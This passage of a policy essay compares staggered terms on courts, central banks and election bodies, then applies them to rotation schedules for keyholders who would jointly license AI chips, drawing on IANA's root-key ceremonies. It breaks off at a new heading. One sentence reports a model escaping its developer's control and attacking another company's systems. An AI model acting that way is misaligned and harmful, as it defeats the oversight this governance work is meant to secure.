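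Term length explains little of the difference between the cases. Brazil's four-year terms produced all the delay they were designed to, while Poland's nine-year terms produced less than a third of theirs in 2015. To capture any of the three bodies that held out, the government needed the agreement of people it did not control. Lula lacked the votes to change the central bank law, López Obrador lacked a two-thirds majority of the deputies, and Trump could not persuade the courts to let him remove Cook without a proper hearing. Law and Justice and Fidesz could fill the seats alone, and those who objected could not stop them.

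The table probably makes staggered terms look weaker than they usually are, because the cases are not a random sample. Lawyers and journalists write more about boards that governments fight over than about boards whose members quietly serve out their terms.

### Where the months went

The next table ranks the causes by the largest number of months that each one took off a government's wait.

| Cause | Largest loss | Other losses |
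|---|---|---|
| Clustered endings | 21 to 31 months in Hungary, together with the new nomination rule | 13 to 21 months in Poland after 2023 |
| Refusal to seat members | 30 months in Poland after 2015 | None measured |
| Early departures | 18 months at Comelec | About 4 months in Poland, twice |
| Removal | At most 12 months at the Federal Trade Commission | None so far at the Federal Reserve |
| Control of the presiding post | 2 months in Poland in 2016 | None measured |

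The clustering of term endings comes first partly because it made other abuses worthwhile. President Duda's refusal to swear in three judges gained his party 30 months only because five terms had ended within 32 days. On an evenly staggered court, the same refusal would have affected at most one judge.

Removal ranks fourth because the table covers only past cases. Trump saved little time by dismissing the Federal Trade Commission's Democrats. But since the Supreme Court's ruling of June 2026, removal eliminates the whole delay at most American commissions, so it would rank first in a future table.

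The presiding post ranks last when measured in months, but it can matter a great deal when its holder controls who hears cases. One president of the Polish Tribunal gave her side working control when it held seven of fifteen seats, and a later president kept five of the other side's eight judges from sitting. At Hungary's central bank, where every member votes on every decision, the governor remained chair for two years after losing control of the interest rate.

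A parliament with enough votes can get round any schedule of terms by enlarging the institution, forcing its members to retire early, or replacing it with a new one.

### Nine Slovak judges and one Saturday

Slovakia's Constitutional Court has thirteen judges with twelve-year terms, longer than any other in the table except the Federal Reserve's. If the terms ended at even intervals, an appointer would wait five and a half to six and a half years for a majority of seven. But nine of the thirteen terms ended on the same day, 16 February 2019, as The Slovak Spectator's *Slovakia faces an important vote* (2019) warned a month beforehand. An appointer in office that day could in principle gain a majority at once.

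No single appointer could fill the nine seats on Slovakia's Constitutional Court, because parliament and the president shared the power. Parliament elects two candidates for every vacancy by simple majority, and the president picks one from each pair, according to OSW's *Paralysis of Slovakia's Constitutional Court* (2019). President Andrej Kiska therefore needed a list of 18 names. Parliament voted twice in the week before the terms ended and elected nobody. Deputies of Smer, the largest governing party, cast blank ballots in protest, as RTVS's *Deadlock at Constitutional Court* reports. Kiska pointed out that everyone had known for twelve years when the terms would end.

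Smer had a motive to wait because Kiska, a strong critic of the party, was due to leave office in June. Robert Fico, Smer's leader and a former prime minister, had applied for a seat on the court himself. When he withdrew that week, he said that "the new judges should be appointed by a new president" (The Irish Times, *Political row poised to paralyse Slovakia's highest court*). An attempt to change how Slovakia appoints these judges had largely failed the previous autumn, although it did introduce a requirement to broadcast the candidates' hearings (Steuer 2019, *The First Live-Broadcast Hearings of Candidates for Constitutional Judges in Slovakia*).

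The court continued with four judges. It needed at least seven to rule on a disputed election, and a losing candidate in that March's presidential election had just gone to court alleging fraud, according to Euronews' *Slovak assembly picks six top judge candidates easing blockage of top court* (2019). The national election committee said the allegation had no basis, but for some weeks no court could decide the case. The winner, Zuzana Čaputová, also needed a properly appointed chair of the court to swear her in, as RTVS's *Kiska appoints three new constitutional court judges* explains.

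Parliament found six candidates in early April, and Kiska appointed three judges on 17 April, including a new chair. The yearbook of the Constitutional Court of the Slovak Republic records that this brought the court to exactly seven judges. In May Kiska said through his spokesman that he would appoint no more until parliament sent him enough names (Visegrad Group's *Kiska refuses to appoint judges before seeing enough candidates* (2019)). Parliament completed the list only on 25 September, according to The Slovak Spectator's *Constitutional Court candidates elected*, and Čaputová then filled the other six seats. Smer probably did not intend its delay to move six appointments from a president it disliked to a liberal anti-corruption lawyer.

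Six of the court's seats stayed empty for more than seven months. The schedule of terms should have kept any one government from changing the court quickly, but it left the court unable to do part of its work. Terms also still end in a cluster, since the nine judges appointed in 2019 for twelve years will all finish their terms in 2031 unless some leave early.

### What larger samples show

Case studies cannot show how often staggered terms work, but simulation is one way to get a larger sample. In *Designing Supreme Court Term Limits*, Chilton, Epps and colleagues simulated what would have happened if the US Supreme Court, whose nine justices serve for life, had adopted staggered 18-year terms in the last century. For each of five published plans, they ran a separate simulation for every adoption year from 1937 to 1970. Each simulation covered fifty years and used the actual presidents and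 Senates. New justices joined at 55 and died at the same rates as real federal judges.

The simulations measured how often the court was extremely unbalanced, meaning that presidents of one party had appointed at least 75% of the justices. The real court was that unbalanced in 59.5% of the years from 1937 to 2020. Under the five plans, the median share ranged from 27.5% to 41.2%, mainly because a schedule removes the effects of luck and well-timed retirements. Jimmy Carter appointed no justices in four years, while Trump appointed three in his first four. Eight of the last nine justices confirmed before the study joined in the first two years of a presidential term, when the president's party controlled the Senate.

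The court would still have been extremely unbalanced in roughly a third of years. Staggering can limit a single president, but a party that keeps winning will still take over the court. With one vacancy every two years, a president who serves two terms makes four appointments, one short of a majority. A party that holds the White House for fourteen years makes seven, enough for extreme imbalance.

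The plans also have a drawback. About 60% of new justices would join a court split five to four between the parties, so most confirmations could decide which party controls it. A Senate hostile to the president would then have a strong reason to reject nominees. The Cato Institute's *Term Limits Won't Fix Court*, which argues against the idea, gives a hypothetical example in which a Republican Senate blocks a Democratic president's nominees in 2025 and 2027. A Republican elected in 2028 could then fill four seats by 2031 instead of two. Under the formula, a president who starts with no appointees should wait eight to ten years to fill a fifth seat, but this president could fill it in 2033, after about four years.

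The results also depend on the model's assumption that justices leave before their terms end only if they die. Few Federal Reserve governors serve their full fourteen years, so it seems optimistic to expect nearly every healthy justice to serve eighteen. A plan can also take a long time to work. The plan that replaces sitting justices on a schedule would take 10.6 years on average to complete, while another that lets them leave when they like would take 52.4.

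For central banks, researchers can compare the law with what happened in practice. In *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (1992), Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti scored the legal independence of central banks in 72 countries over four decades and separately measured how often governors changed. Frequent changes look like a sign of political interference, and later studies treated them as one.

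The measure has a flaw, however. *Does High Inflation Cause Central Bankers to Lose their Job?* (2007) covers 137 countries from 1970 to 2004 and finds that governors were more likely to leave office in years of high inflation, around elections and during political instability. If high inflation leads to governors losing their jobs, a link between turnover and inflation does not show that interference caused the inflation. Once the analysis accounts for this, turnover no longer explains differences in inflation between countries. *When is a central bank governor replaced?* (Dreher, Sturm and de Haan, 2010) looks only at governors who left before their legal terms ended and again finds political and regime instability among the predictors of departure.

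Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell (2026), in *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence*, try to separate political changes of governor from routine ones. They collected all 132 changes in 28 economies between 2000 and 2024, including those in Hungary, Brazil and the United States. They set aside exits that followed clear rules and showed no sign of political friction or favour, and all three read the news coverage of the rest. By their count, 38% of all the changes were politically motivated. The share was 48% in emerging markets and 13% in advanced economies. Governors who left in a political change had served an average of 3.4 years, compared with 6.1 years for the others.

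The method partly creates that gap, because removal before the end of a term is one of the criteria for classifying a change as political. Comparing political changes with legal protection is more informative. If legal protection worked as intended, political changes would be rarer where it is stronger, but Bolhuis and colleagues found a very low correlation between the two. Meanwhile, Eijffinger and de Haan (2026), in *Central bank independence*, cite a count in which reforms after 2016 increased legal independence in 35 cases and reduced it in seven, although another researcher they cite finds many more reductions over the past two decades.

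Few governors have the full set of protections. Central Banking's *Governors serve unlimited terms in half of central banks* reports that only three of 64 central banks surveyed in 2025 restrict governors to a single term, and that most governors can lose their posts early. All these studies also cover only governors, not boards. András Simor served his full six years in Hungary, which would count as a success in a study of governors' tenure, but his side had lost its majority on the council two years before he left.

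The closest equivalent for judges is Melton and Ginsburg's *Does De Jure Judicial Independence Really Matter?*, which compares the legal protections in constitutional texts with judges' independence in practice. Only the rules on selecting and removing judges made a difference, and they worked in combination. The effect was strongest in authoritarian regimes and where something checked the executive's power. This correlation cannot prove that the rules caused the independence, since countries that write such rules may differ in other ways, but it fits the cases in the table. Poland had nine-year terms, but a bare majority could fill the seats alone. The Federal Trade Commission's seven-year terms lost most of their force once the protection against removal was gone.

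### Should past majorities rule present ones?

The democratic objection to long terms is that they leave power with the appointees of governments that voters have already rejected. Lula's voters lived for two years with interest rates set by a committee mostly appointed under his opponent. A fixed schedule of appointments also delays a government that wants to repair a captured court for as long as it delays one that wants to capture it. Vicki Jackson, a constitutional lawyer, accepts part of this objection in *Packages of judicial independence*, which treats the rules on selecting, keeping and removing judges as one package. She argues that judges need independence, but that judicial review in a democracy also needs some kind of accountability to be legitimate.

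Tom Ginsburg, who co-wrote the study of judges' protections, is also known for answering the objection with what is usually called the insurance argument. A party that is sure of winning every election has no use for a court it cannot control, but one that may lose the next election could soon be in opposition and want an independent court to hear its complaints. Politicians who are unsure of re-election therefore gain from giving up some power now to bodies that neither side controls, because this limits what they could lose later.

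The table partly supports both arguments, and which one applies depends on how long one party governs. On an evenly staggered body with terms of $T$ years, a party that makes every appointment for $P$ years fills $P/T$ of the seats. With nine-year terms, that is 44% after four years and 89% after eight. If parties alternate every four years, neither is likely to have an overwhelming majority, so the body works as insurance for both. But when one party has governed for eight years, its successor faces a hostile court under the same terms, as Tusk's coalition did.

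The objection is therefore strongest after a long period of one-party government. It is weaker against staggering than against length, because regular vacancies guarantee each new majority a share of the seats. American supporters of 18-year terms count this turnover as an advantage. The Brennan Center, an advocacy group, argues in *Supreme Court Term Limits* that staggered terms would bring the Supreme Court closer to prevailing public values, since its members now leave when they die or choose to.

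The insurance argument fits Brazil well. Bolsonaro signed the law on fixed terms less than two years before he lost an election, and his appointees then kept their majority for two years under his opponent. The argument also explains why Fidesz took what it could in 2010, since a party with two thirds of the seats had little fear of losing soon.

Civic Platform's behaviour in 2015 fits Ginsburg's logic badly. The party had good reason to expect defeat, so it should have wanted a neutral Tribunal, but it tried to fill two seats that belonged to the next Sejm. A party about to lose would like a neutral court, but it would like a friendly one even more, so the fear of losing that makes politicians create independent bodies also makes them rush through last-minute appointments. In this case the attempt wasn't worthwhile, because the two extra seats would have delayed the other side's majority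 on the Tribunal by only about a month.

The insurance that long terms provide also depends on the next government honouring them. The long terms that Fidesz gave its appointees protected some of them for only a few months after Tisza won two thirds of the seats. Long terms fail as protection when the winner has an overwhelming majority, which is when the losing side needs them most.

### When delay is worth having

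Delay helps preserve an institution's independence only if an election, a court ruling or resistance in the legislature comes before the delay runs out.

At the Federal Reserve, a court ruling and an election both came before the vacancy that could give Trump his fourth seat, which was due 36 months into his term. The Supreme Court kept Cook in her seat after 17 months, and the Democrats won the Senate after 21, which gave them the power to refuse his nominees. In Hungary nothing came in time, because Orbán's appointees had their majority after ten months, almost three years before the next parliamentary election.

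Poland's lawful appointment schedule would have delayed a Law and Justice majority on the Constitutional Tribunal until about two months after an election, which was just long enough. The courts helped less. The Tribunal ruled on the disputed seats within three weeks of the government's taking office but could not make the President obey, and the European Court of Human Rights did not rule until 2021.

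Some of the schedules let a government appoint a majority before the next election even when everyone follows them. In Brazil, a president gets a majority of appointees after 24 months, and the next presidential election came after 45. An evenly staggered version of Hungary's council would have had a new majority after 31 to 41 months, and Hungary elects its parliament every four years. In both countries the terms could only give legislators and investors time to react. That may have been enough in Brazil, since Lula's appointees later raised interest rates.

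## What keyholders for AI computing power would control

Courts depend on other people to carry out their decisions, as President Duda showed when he ignored the Polish Tribunal's ruling on the oaths. Keyholders, who would jointly hold the cryptographic keys to large clusters of AI chips, would have more direct power, because the chips would not run without enough of their signatures. No such group exists yet, but researchers have worked out parts of how one might operate, and the internet has had a comparable arrangement since 2010.

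### Why anyone would share the keys

Training the most capable AI systems takes thousands of specialised chips, usually in one large data centre. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that this makes computing power easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI. People can copy data, algorithms and finished models almost for free, but chips are physical objects. A few companies dominate key steps of chip production, and large clusters use so much electricity that they are hard to hide.

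A government or company that alone controlled the largest clusters might have AI systems that nobody else could match, and could use them to take or keep power. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes the international version of this fear, in which an AI race ends with one state or bloc securely dominant. Giving a single regulator control of the chips would only move the problem to the regulator. Sastry and colleagues warn that governments could use controls on computing power to infringe civil liberties and entrench authoritarian regimes.

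A single government can already restrict who uses an AI model. In 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, an AI company, to suspend foreigners' access to its models Claude Mythos and Fable. Anthropic could not separate American users from the rest, so it disabled the models for everyone, according to Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence*.

Sastry and colleagues did propose requiring several parties, such as regulators, independent auditors or an international body, to consent to large training runs. Each party could veto a run, because chips would start a job only once all of them had digitally signed it. The paper compares this to the locks on nuclear weapons, which more than one authorised person must open. It calls the proposal speculative and perhaps justified only in extreme scenarios, and its 19 authors disagree about which of the paper's mechanisms would be desirable.

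The paper also raises two objections. The first is that anyone with a veto gains enormous power over technical progress and may block useful work. The second is that keyholders need to know enough about a training run to judge it, but the details may be trade secrets. The paper suggests research into zero-knowledge proofs, which would let a developer prove a claim about a run without revealing anything else.

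### Licences that run out

In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposes building thousands of small circuits called security blocks into every AI chip. Each block controls a simple operation the chip needs, such as adding numbers or routing data, and counts how many more times that operation may run. The count starts at zero when the chip powers on, rises when the block receives a valid licence, and falls by one each time the operation runs. The block stops the operation whenever the count is zero.

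To get a licence, the block generates a random number and sends it to the authoriser, probably through the chip's owner. The authoriser signs the number with a private key. The block checks the signature with a matching public key, which the manufacturer has built permanently into the circuit. Because the number is new each time, nobody can reuse an old licence. The public key can only check signatures, so taking a chip apart would not help anyone forge a signature.

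Petrie estimates that 10,000 of these blocks would take up about 0.5% of the area of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. An attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the operations they control. The design is meant to stop a secret project with a billion-dollar budget and, more ambitiously, a state that possesses the chips.

The keys would then become the obvious target. A thief who got the private key could issue unlimited licences, and someone who destroyed every copy could disable the chips permanently. Petrie recommends keeping backups in different places and requiring several independent parties to cooperate to use the key, but leaves the choice of those parties outside the paper's scope.

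Aarne and Petrie discuss a more adaptable system called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. A processor attached to each AI chip would enforce rules that can change over time. For example, it might block training models above a certain size unless they pass safety checks. In the basic version, a small set of approvers, probably major states or blocs, would all have to sign each update. The rules would expire after perhaps three months, and if the approvers could not agree on new ones, a majority could extend the old ones.

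That extension rule is hard to design. If extending the rules required every approver's signature, a single approver could threaten to shut down all the chips by refusing to sign. If it required a majority of three approvers, two could make the same threat to force concessions from the third. But if one signature were enough, an approver could agree to stricter rules in public and secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres.

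Only parts of these systems exist. Cloud companies already use hardware that can prove which software it is running, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that a substantial, though narrowing, gap remains between this hardware and a system that could resist a state with physical access to the chips. Petrie presents a design but reports no prototype. New hardware takes years to design and manufacture, and longer to replace the chips already in use.

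### Three signatures out of five

In a K-of-N arrangement, any K of N keyholders can authorise an action together. Suppose five people hold keys and three must sign each licence. A thief with two keys cannot issue a licence, and if two keyholders lose theirs, the other three still can. It takes three keyholders to issue a licence and also three to block one by refusing to sign.

One way to build this is to give each keyholder a separate key and have a device count the signatures. Another is to split a single key into shares. For a 3-of-5 split, take the secret number $s$ and choose a curve

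$$f(x) = s + ax + bx^2$$

and give each keyholder one point on it. Three points determine the curve and therefore $s$, while two points are compatible with every possible $s$. If the secret is 7, with $a = 2$ and $b = 1$, the first three keyholders receive the values 10, 15 and 22. Together they can calculate $3 \times 10 - 3 \times 15 + 22 = 7$. Real systems use far larger numbers and a form of arithmetic that wraps around, so that the shares give no hint of the secret's size.

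Firms that look after digital currency already use signature counting, in which a secure device checks the approvals and, when there are enough, signs the payment with a master key. *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures* (2026) points out that anyone who steals enough approvers' keys has complete control, and anyone who compromises the device can bypass the approvers.

Petrie's chips would probably need such a device too if keyholders are ever to be replaced, because a public key built into a circuit can't be changed. Whoever ran the device would need to be as independent as the keyholders.

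### Stopping by default or running by default

Chips can be set to stop unless enough keyholders consent, or to run unless enough keyholders object. Petrie chose to have them stop by default because an "off" signal can't reliably reach chips that are in an unknown place, shielded and disconnected from the internet. Running by default is more practical for a data centre at a known address, where the authorities can cut the power.

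In a 3-of-5 arrangement, a government needs three keyholders on its side to make the chips run or to make them stop, whichever is the default. The choice of default matters more when four of the five must agree.

| | Chips stop unless four consent | Chips run unless four object |
|---|---|---|
| Keyholders needed to keep the chips running | 4 | 2 |
| Keyholders needed to stop the chips | 2 | 4 |
| Result if two of the five seats are empty | Chips stop | Chips run |

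A government that wanted to use a cluster to stay in power would need two friendly keyholders to prevent a shutdown if the chips ran by default, but four if the chips stopped by default. Stopping by default therefore protects better against this kind of abuse, but it lets any two keyholders switch off the chips for everyone, including hospitals and businesses that depend on them.

It also makes vacancies dangerous. Slovakia's Constitutional Court still did part of its work with six seats empty, but two empty seats among these five keyholders would stop every chip once the current licences ran out.

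Aarne and Petrie suggest a compromise in which a licence from any one of several major states would be enough to keep chips running, so all of those states would have to refuse before anyone's chips stopped. This guards well against abuse of the off-switch, but each of those states could keep its own clusters running whatever the others thought.

Another compromise is to let small clusters and previously approved jobs keep running during a deadlock among the keyholders. That would make a deadlock less harmful, but somebody has to approve the permanent exceptions. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) says only that who may sign them "would need to be decided very deliberately".

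### The volunteers who unlock the internet's root key

The closest working model protects the domain name system, which turns website names into numerical addresses. Digital signatures let computers detect forged answers, and trust in those signatures depends on a single root key. Public Technical Identifiers operates the key and performs a function known as IANA under contract to ICANN, which coordinates internet names.

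The operator keeps the key in tamper-resistant devices at two sites in the United States and usually holds four signing ceremonies a year. It invites volunteers from the internet community, called trusted community representatives, to take part. Twenty-one are active, according to IANA's *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives*. Fourteen are crypto officers, seven for each site, who help activate the devices. The other seven hold shares of a key that decrypts the backup.

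IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of a site's seven crypto officers to activate the root key, and five of the seven shareholders to recover the backup key. The officers' smart cards stay at the site in safe deposit boxes, and the officers hold the physical keys to the boxes. Every card has the same PIN, which is printed in the policy, so security depends on who can get at the cards.

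Anyone may volunteer except people from the organisations involved in managing the root (Public Technical Identifiers, ICANN and Verisign). Candidates submit a statement of interest and pass a background check. IANA looks for integrity, technical understanding and a mix of countries and backgrounds. The representatives are unpaid, although they can get travel support and a stipend. The operator chooses the people who are supposed to watch over it, and no government appoints them.

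Crypto officers have no fixed term. IANA can make officers retire once they have served more than five years, starting with the longest-serving, but it forces at most one to retire this way per scheduled ceremony. If an officer resigns, IANA replaces that officer instead of forcing another to retire. Departing officers stay until a successor can start, much like holdover judges on a court. The seven shareholders have no term limit.

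Turnover has been uneven. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists one crypto officer and three shareholders who have served since 2010. At the eastern site, IANA replaced all seven crypto officers between 2022 and 2025, including three in 2022 alone, which is enough to activate the key. Most had started together in 2010, so they were ready to leave at about the same time. Davies (2022), in slides for an ICANN meeting, asked for "an orderly, staggered change" so that knowledge would not be lost. The operator could have used these replacements to pack the group, which is not to suggest that it did.

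The representatives also have less power than one would expect from the numbers. If the crypto officers are unavailable and a signature is about to expire, IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025) lets staff drill open the safe deposit boxes while being filmed. If neither site is accessible, staff can create a temporary key elsewhere. The procedure is meant for emergencies, but staff could physically drill open the boxes if the officers refused to cooperate, too. The officers are therefore closer to witnesses than to people with a veto. *Signing the root in public* (2025), a representative's post on the blog of APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet address registry, similarly describes the role as oversight that helps the public trust the system.

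This weakness exists for a good reason. Root signatures expire, so if nobody made new ones, computers that check them would stop accepting answers. The operator can't let the absence of three volunteers cause that. It can also sign further ahead. In April 2020, early in the pandemic, it signed keys for three calendar quarters at one ceremony, according to IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies*. The next ceremony took place almost ten months later.

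AI chips that stop unless keyholders renew their licences would put the same pressure on whoever ran them. Longer licences would ease that pressure, but they would also let chips run for longer after the keyholders withdrew consent. An emergency bypass would ease it too, but anyone able to use the bypass could run the chips without the keyholders' consent.

### One official with a switch

A limited search of laws, company policies and treaty drafts from 2025 and 2026 found none that sets terms of office for people who would hold keys to AI chips. Legislators have mostly discussed emergency shutdowns ordered by a single authority.

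In the United States, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill after OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had escaped its control and attacked another company's systems. The bill would require AI companies to build systems that can be shut down (Vísir, *Vilja tryggja að hægt sé að óvirkja gervigreindina*). It would also let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or stop a model that cost at least $100 million to train, with fines of up to $20 million a day (James, 2026, *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*). A separate bill, the Chip Security Act, would require advanced chips to verify their location (Kellerman, *This Chip will Self-Destruct*), which is useful against smuggling but does not involve keyholders.

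In Britain, the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones proposed giving ministers emergency powers to shut down AI systems and data centres, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. Hale (2026) reports in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* that by mid-September 2026 the government had rejected calls for a kill switch.

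Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, objects that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would use such a switch, what it would turn off and when that would be justified. The US bill does name a department, but the president can fire its head at will. A new president could therefore control the switch within days or weeks, by putting his own choice or an acting official in the post. By comparison, a Brazilian president waits 24 months for a majority on the central bank's rate-setting committee.

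## A rotation schedule that outlasts one electoral majority

Dividing an AI off-switch among nine keyholders changes little if a new government can choose most of them within a year or two. A useful schedule must ensure that a government that fills every vacancy with a loyal keyholder still has fewer than the K keys it needs when its electoral term of E years ends. The figures here are calculated from the formula for evenly staggered terms and are not findings about a real institution.

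### How long nine keyholders must serve

The condition is the same as for the election commissions, with keys in place of votes. Even with the worst timing, when a term ends on the government's first day, N keyholders with evenly staggered terms of T years pass the test if

$$T > \frac{E \times N}{K-1}$$

With nine keyholders and a four-year electoral term, keyholders must serve more than 9 years if five signatures are required (5-of-9) and more than 6 years if seven are required (7-of-9). With a five-year electoral term, they must serve more than 11.25 years and 7.5 years, respectively.

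Chilton and colleagues give matching figures for the US Supreme Court. With nine seats, a president would make four appointments per four-year term if justices served nine years, three if they served twelve, and two if they served eighteen.

So far the government starts with no friends among the keyholders, and everyone serves a full term. Let *f* be the number of friendly keyholders whose terms outlast the government's, and *r* the number of other keyholders who leave early and whom the government replaces. Each of these saves the government one vacancy, so the condition becomes

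$$T > \frac{E \times N}{K-f-r-1}$$

| Starting position | Terms must exceed, at 5-of-9 | Terms must exceed, at 7-of-9 |
|---|---|---|
| Four-year government, no friends, no early departures | 9 years | 6 years |
| Five-year government, no friends, no early departures | 11.25 years | 7.5 years |
| Four-year government, one friend | 12 years | 7.2 years |
| Four-year government, one friend and one early departure | 18 years | 9 years |
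| Five-year government, one friend and one early departure | 22.5 years | 11.25 years |

A designer should expect a group of nine to lose about one member early every four years. That estimate comes from IANA's list of everyone who has helped guard the internet's root key since 2010, including those still serving. Of the 19 crypto officers and shareholders who have retired, six left before completing nine years. These volunteers attend a few ceremonies a year and no president wants to fill their seats, so keyholders for AI chips might leave sooner.

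The list also suggests that people would be willing to serve nine-year terms, since the retired representatives served about ten and a half years on average. One of them, Martinez Cagnazzo (2025), writes in *15 Years Safeguarding the Internet Root* that he held the role with honour. Eighteen-year terms would be much harder to fill, which rules out 5-of-9 if a single government makes all the appointments. Nine-year terms at 7-of-9 are just on the limit, so whether they are long enough depends on the date they end.

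### What a high threshold costs

If a decision requires seven of nine keys, any three keyholders can block it. With nine-year terms and the worst timing, a government can choose three keyholders in two years, halfway through its own term. If a decision requires only five keys, the government needs five to block it, the same number it needs to act.

How much this matters depends on what the chips do by default. If they stop unless seven keyholders consent, a government with three keys can shut them down but cannot run anything on them. That is harmless if the danger is a government using a cluster to stay in power. A shutdown would also affect everyone else who depends on the chips, so only the largest jobs should need licences.

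If the chips run unless seven keyholders object, three friendly keyholders can prevent a shutdown of whatever the government is running. The high threshold is then dangerous, because a government can gain that protection in only two years. Anyone who wants chips to run by default should keep the threshold at five objections.

High thresholds also give power to whoever decides which members may take their seats. A full bench of the Polish Constitutional Tribunal needs eleven of its fifteen judges, and only nine were sitting at the start of April 2026, according to Infostart's *Alkotmányos káosz fenyeget Lengyelországban* (2026). President Nawrocki then swore in two of the six newly elected judges, which made eleven. His office argued that two were enough for a full bench, according to Anews' *Poland heads for constitutional crisis as gov't bypasses president on judge swearing-in* (2026). If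 seven of nine keyholders had to agree, two empty seats would give each of the remaining seven a veto, and a third empty seat would block all decisions.

### One schedule in full

A hypothetical country votes every four years in November, and its new government takes office in January. Parties on both sides agree on nine keyholders, who start work on 1 July of Year 0. The keyholders draw lots for first terms of one to nine years, each a different length. Every later term lasts nine years, so one term ends every 30 June.

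Government A is in office at the start. Government B takes over in January of Year 2, C in Year 6 and D in Year 10. The table shows who chose the nine keyholders after each handover.

| 30 June of | Seat filled | Filled by | Founders left | Chosen by A | Chosen by B | Chosen by C | Chosen by D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 1 | A | 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Year 2 | 2 | B | 7 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
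| Year 3 | 3 | B | 6 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Year 4 | 4 | B | 5 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Year 5 | 5 | B | 4 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Year 6 | 6 | C | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Year 7 | 7 | C | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Year 8 | 8 | C | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Year 9 | 9 | C | 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Year 10 | 1 | D | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

No government chooses more than four of the nine keyholders. But if B and D belong to the same party, that party has chosen five of the nine by 30 June of Year 10, six months after D takes office. If two parties keep alternating, this happens after every change of government. The formula does not show how early it happens, because it counts only the one B appointee whose term outlasts D's.

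If five of the nine keys are enough to act, this schedule could therefore give each new government control within months. Requiring seven keys prevents either party from acting without the other side's consent, because neither ever holds more than five, or six after one early departure. Once the founders have left, each side also holds at least three keys, enough to block any action.

The nine founders should draw lots for their terms only after they are appointed. The study of twelve US commissions found that presidents tend to give their own partisans the terms with the most time left, which they can't do if nobody knows who will draw which term. The cross-party agreement matters just as much, because if Government A had picked all nine founders alone, five of them would still hold keys until 30 June of Year 5, even if it had lost office in Year 2.

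The Arbitrum network, which processes cryptocurrency transactions, has a council of twelve keyholders elected in two groups of six. *Security Council Election Process Improvements* proposed holding elections every twelve months instead of every six. A faction that won two elections in a row could still replace the whole council within a year of its first win. Taking over the council would be slower if seats opened one at a time.

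Under this calendar, one term ends each 30 June, never between an election and the handover of power, and the government in office that day fills the seat. Poland's five vacancies in the weeks around the 2015 election would have been spread over five summers. A government that takes office in January gets its first vacancy after almost six months and its fifth after about 54, when its four-year term is already over. An early election could give a government that fifth vacancy, for example by bringing it into office in June.

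Nobody serves twice, including a founding keyholder who draws a one-year term. This means losing someone already trained, but an exception would give those with short terms a reason to please the government. Promotion can have the same effect, as when Duterte made a sitting election commissioner the chair.

A later job can also be a reward. Chilton and colleagues call this the final period problem and recommend barring judges from certain jobs after they leave. In 42% of the years they simulated, a justice in the last year of a term was in the majority on a court split five to four. For keyholders, the bar should cover senior government posts and jobs at companies that need their signatures. A decent pension would make the bar easier to accept.

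**Early departures.** Under such a schedule, a replacement serves only the rest of the term. When two Polish judges died in 2017, their successors instead received full nine-year terms, which extended one party's majority by nine months. Limiting the replacement's term still lets the government of the day choose the replacement. Chilton and colleagues suggest that a president name backups at the time of the original appointment, so that the same president's choice fills the seat if the appointee leaves early.

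Backups would reduce *r* to zero, which would cut the required term at 7-of-9 with one friend from 9 years to 7.2. They would also remove most of the reward for pushing a keyholder out. IANA already has 12 backups for its 21 active representatives, but it chooses all of them itself, so its arrangement does not show how backups chosen by rival politicians would behave.

The schedule needs a fallback for stalled appointments. An independent panel publishes a shortlist in March, and if the government has not chosen anyone by 30 June, an official draws a name from the shortlist the next day. The deadline must be a fixed calendar date that does not depend on an institution acting first. In Mexico, the lottery for the election council could not start because the Chamber had never issued the call that sets the deadline. Stalling is a serious risk wherever two institutions must agree on an appointment.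 In simulations by Chilton and colleagues, 62% to 75% of vacancies arose while the president's opponents controlled the Senate, depending on the plan.

If the responsible official has not received a new keyholder's oath within a week, the keyholder can swear it in writing before a notary. The Venice Commission's *Opinion on the powers of the President* (2026) recommends a similar solution for Poland and regards the President's part in the oath as ceremonial. If the President delays or refuses, a Constitutional Tribunal judge should be able to swear without him, provided that the oath has the prescribed form, someone verifies it, and the President receives a record of it, according to TVN24's *Jest opinia Komisji Weneckiej w sprawie ślubowania sędziów Trybunału Konstytucyjnego*.

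This advice came in October 2026, six months after four of the judges tried something very similar. Having the rule in the statute beforehand would have helped. According to Notes from Poland's *Polish constitutional court endorses president's right not to swear in new judges* (2026), the European Court of Human Rights ordered the Tribunal in May to accept the four. The Tribunal denied that court's authority over the matter and then effectively endorsed Nawrocki's position.

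**Holdovers.** An outgoing keyholder may stay for up to 60 days to finish the handover. A US Federal Reserve governor can stay indefinitely if the Senate keeps rejecting successors. Keyholders don't need a long extension because the draw produces a successor at once.

The keyholders take turns presiding for a year, in order of seniority, and the presiding member cannot decide who takes part. Bogdan Święczkowski's conduct at the Polish Tribunal shows why that limit matters. When six new judges arrived in April, offices and cases were ready for only two. He told the other four that he needed the President's written confirmation of their oaths, and admitted that custom, not the law, required this. The next day they brought a notary's record with the stamp of the President's office, according to Polityka's *Wojna pozycyjna o Trybunał*, but he still kept them from hearing cases.

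### Three appointers instead of one

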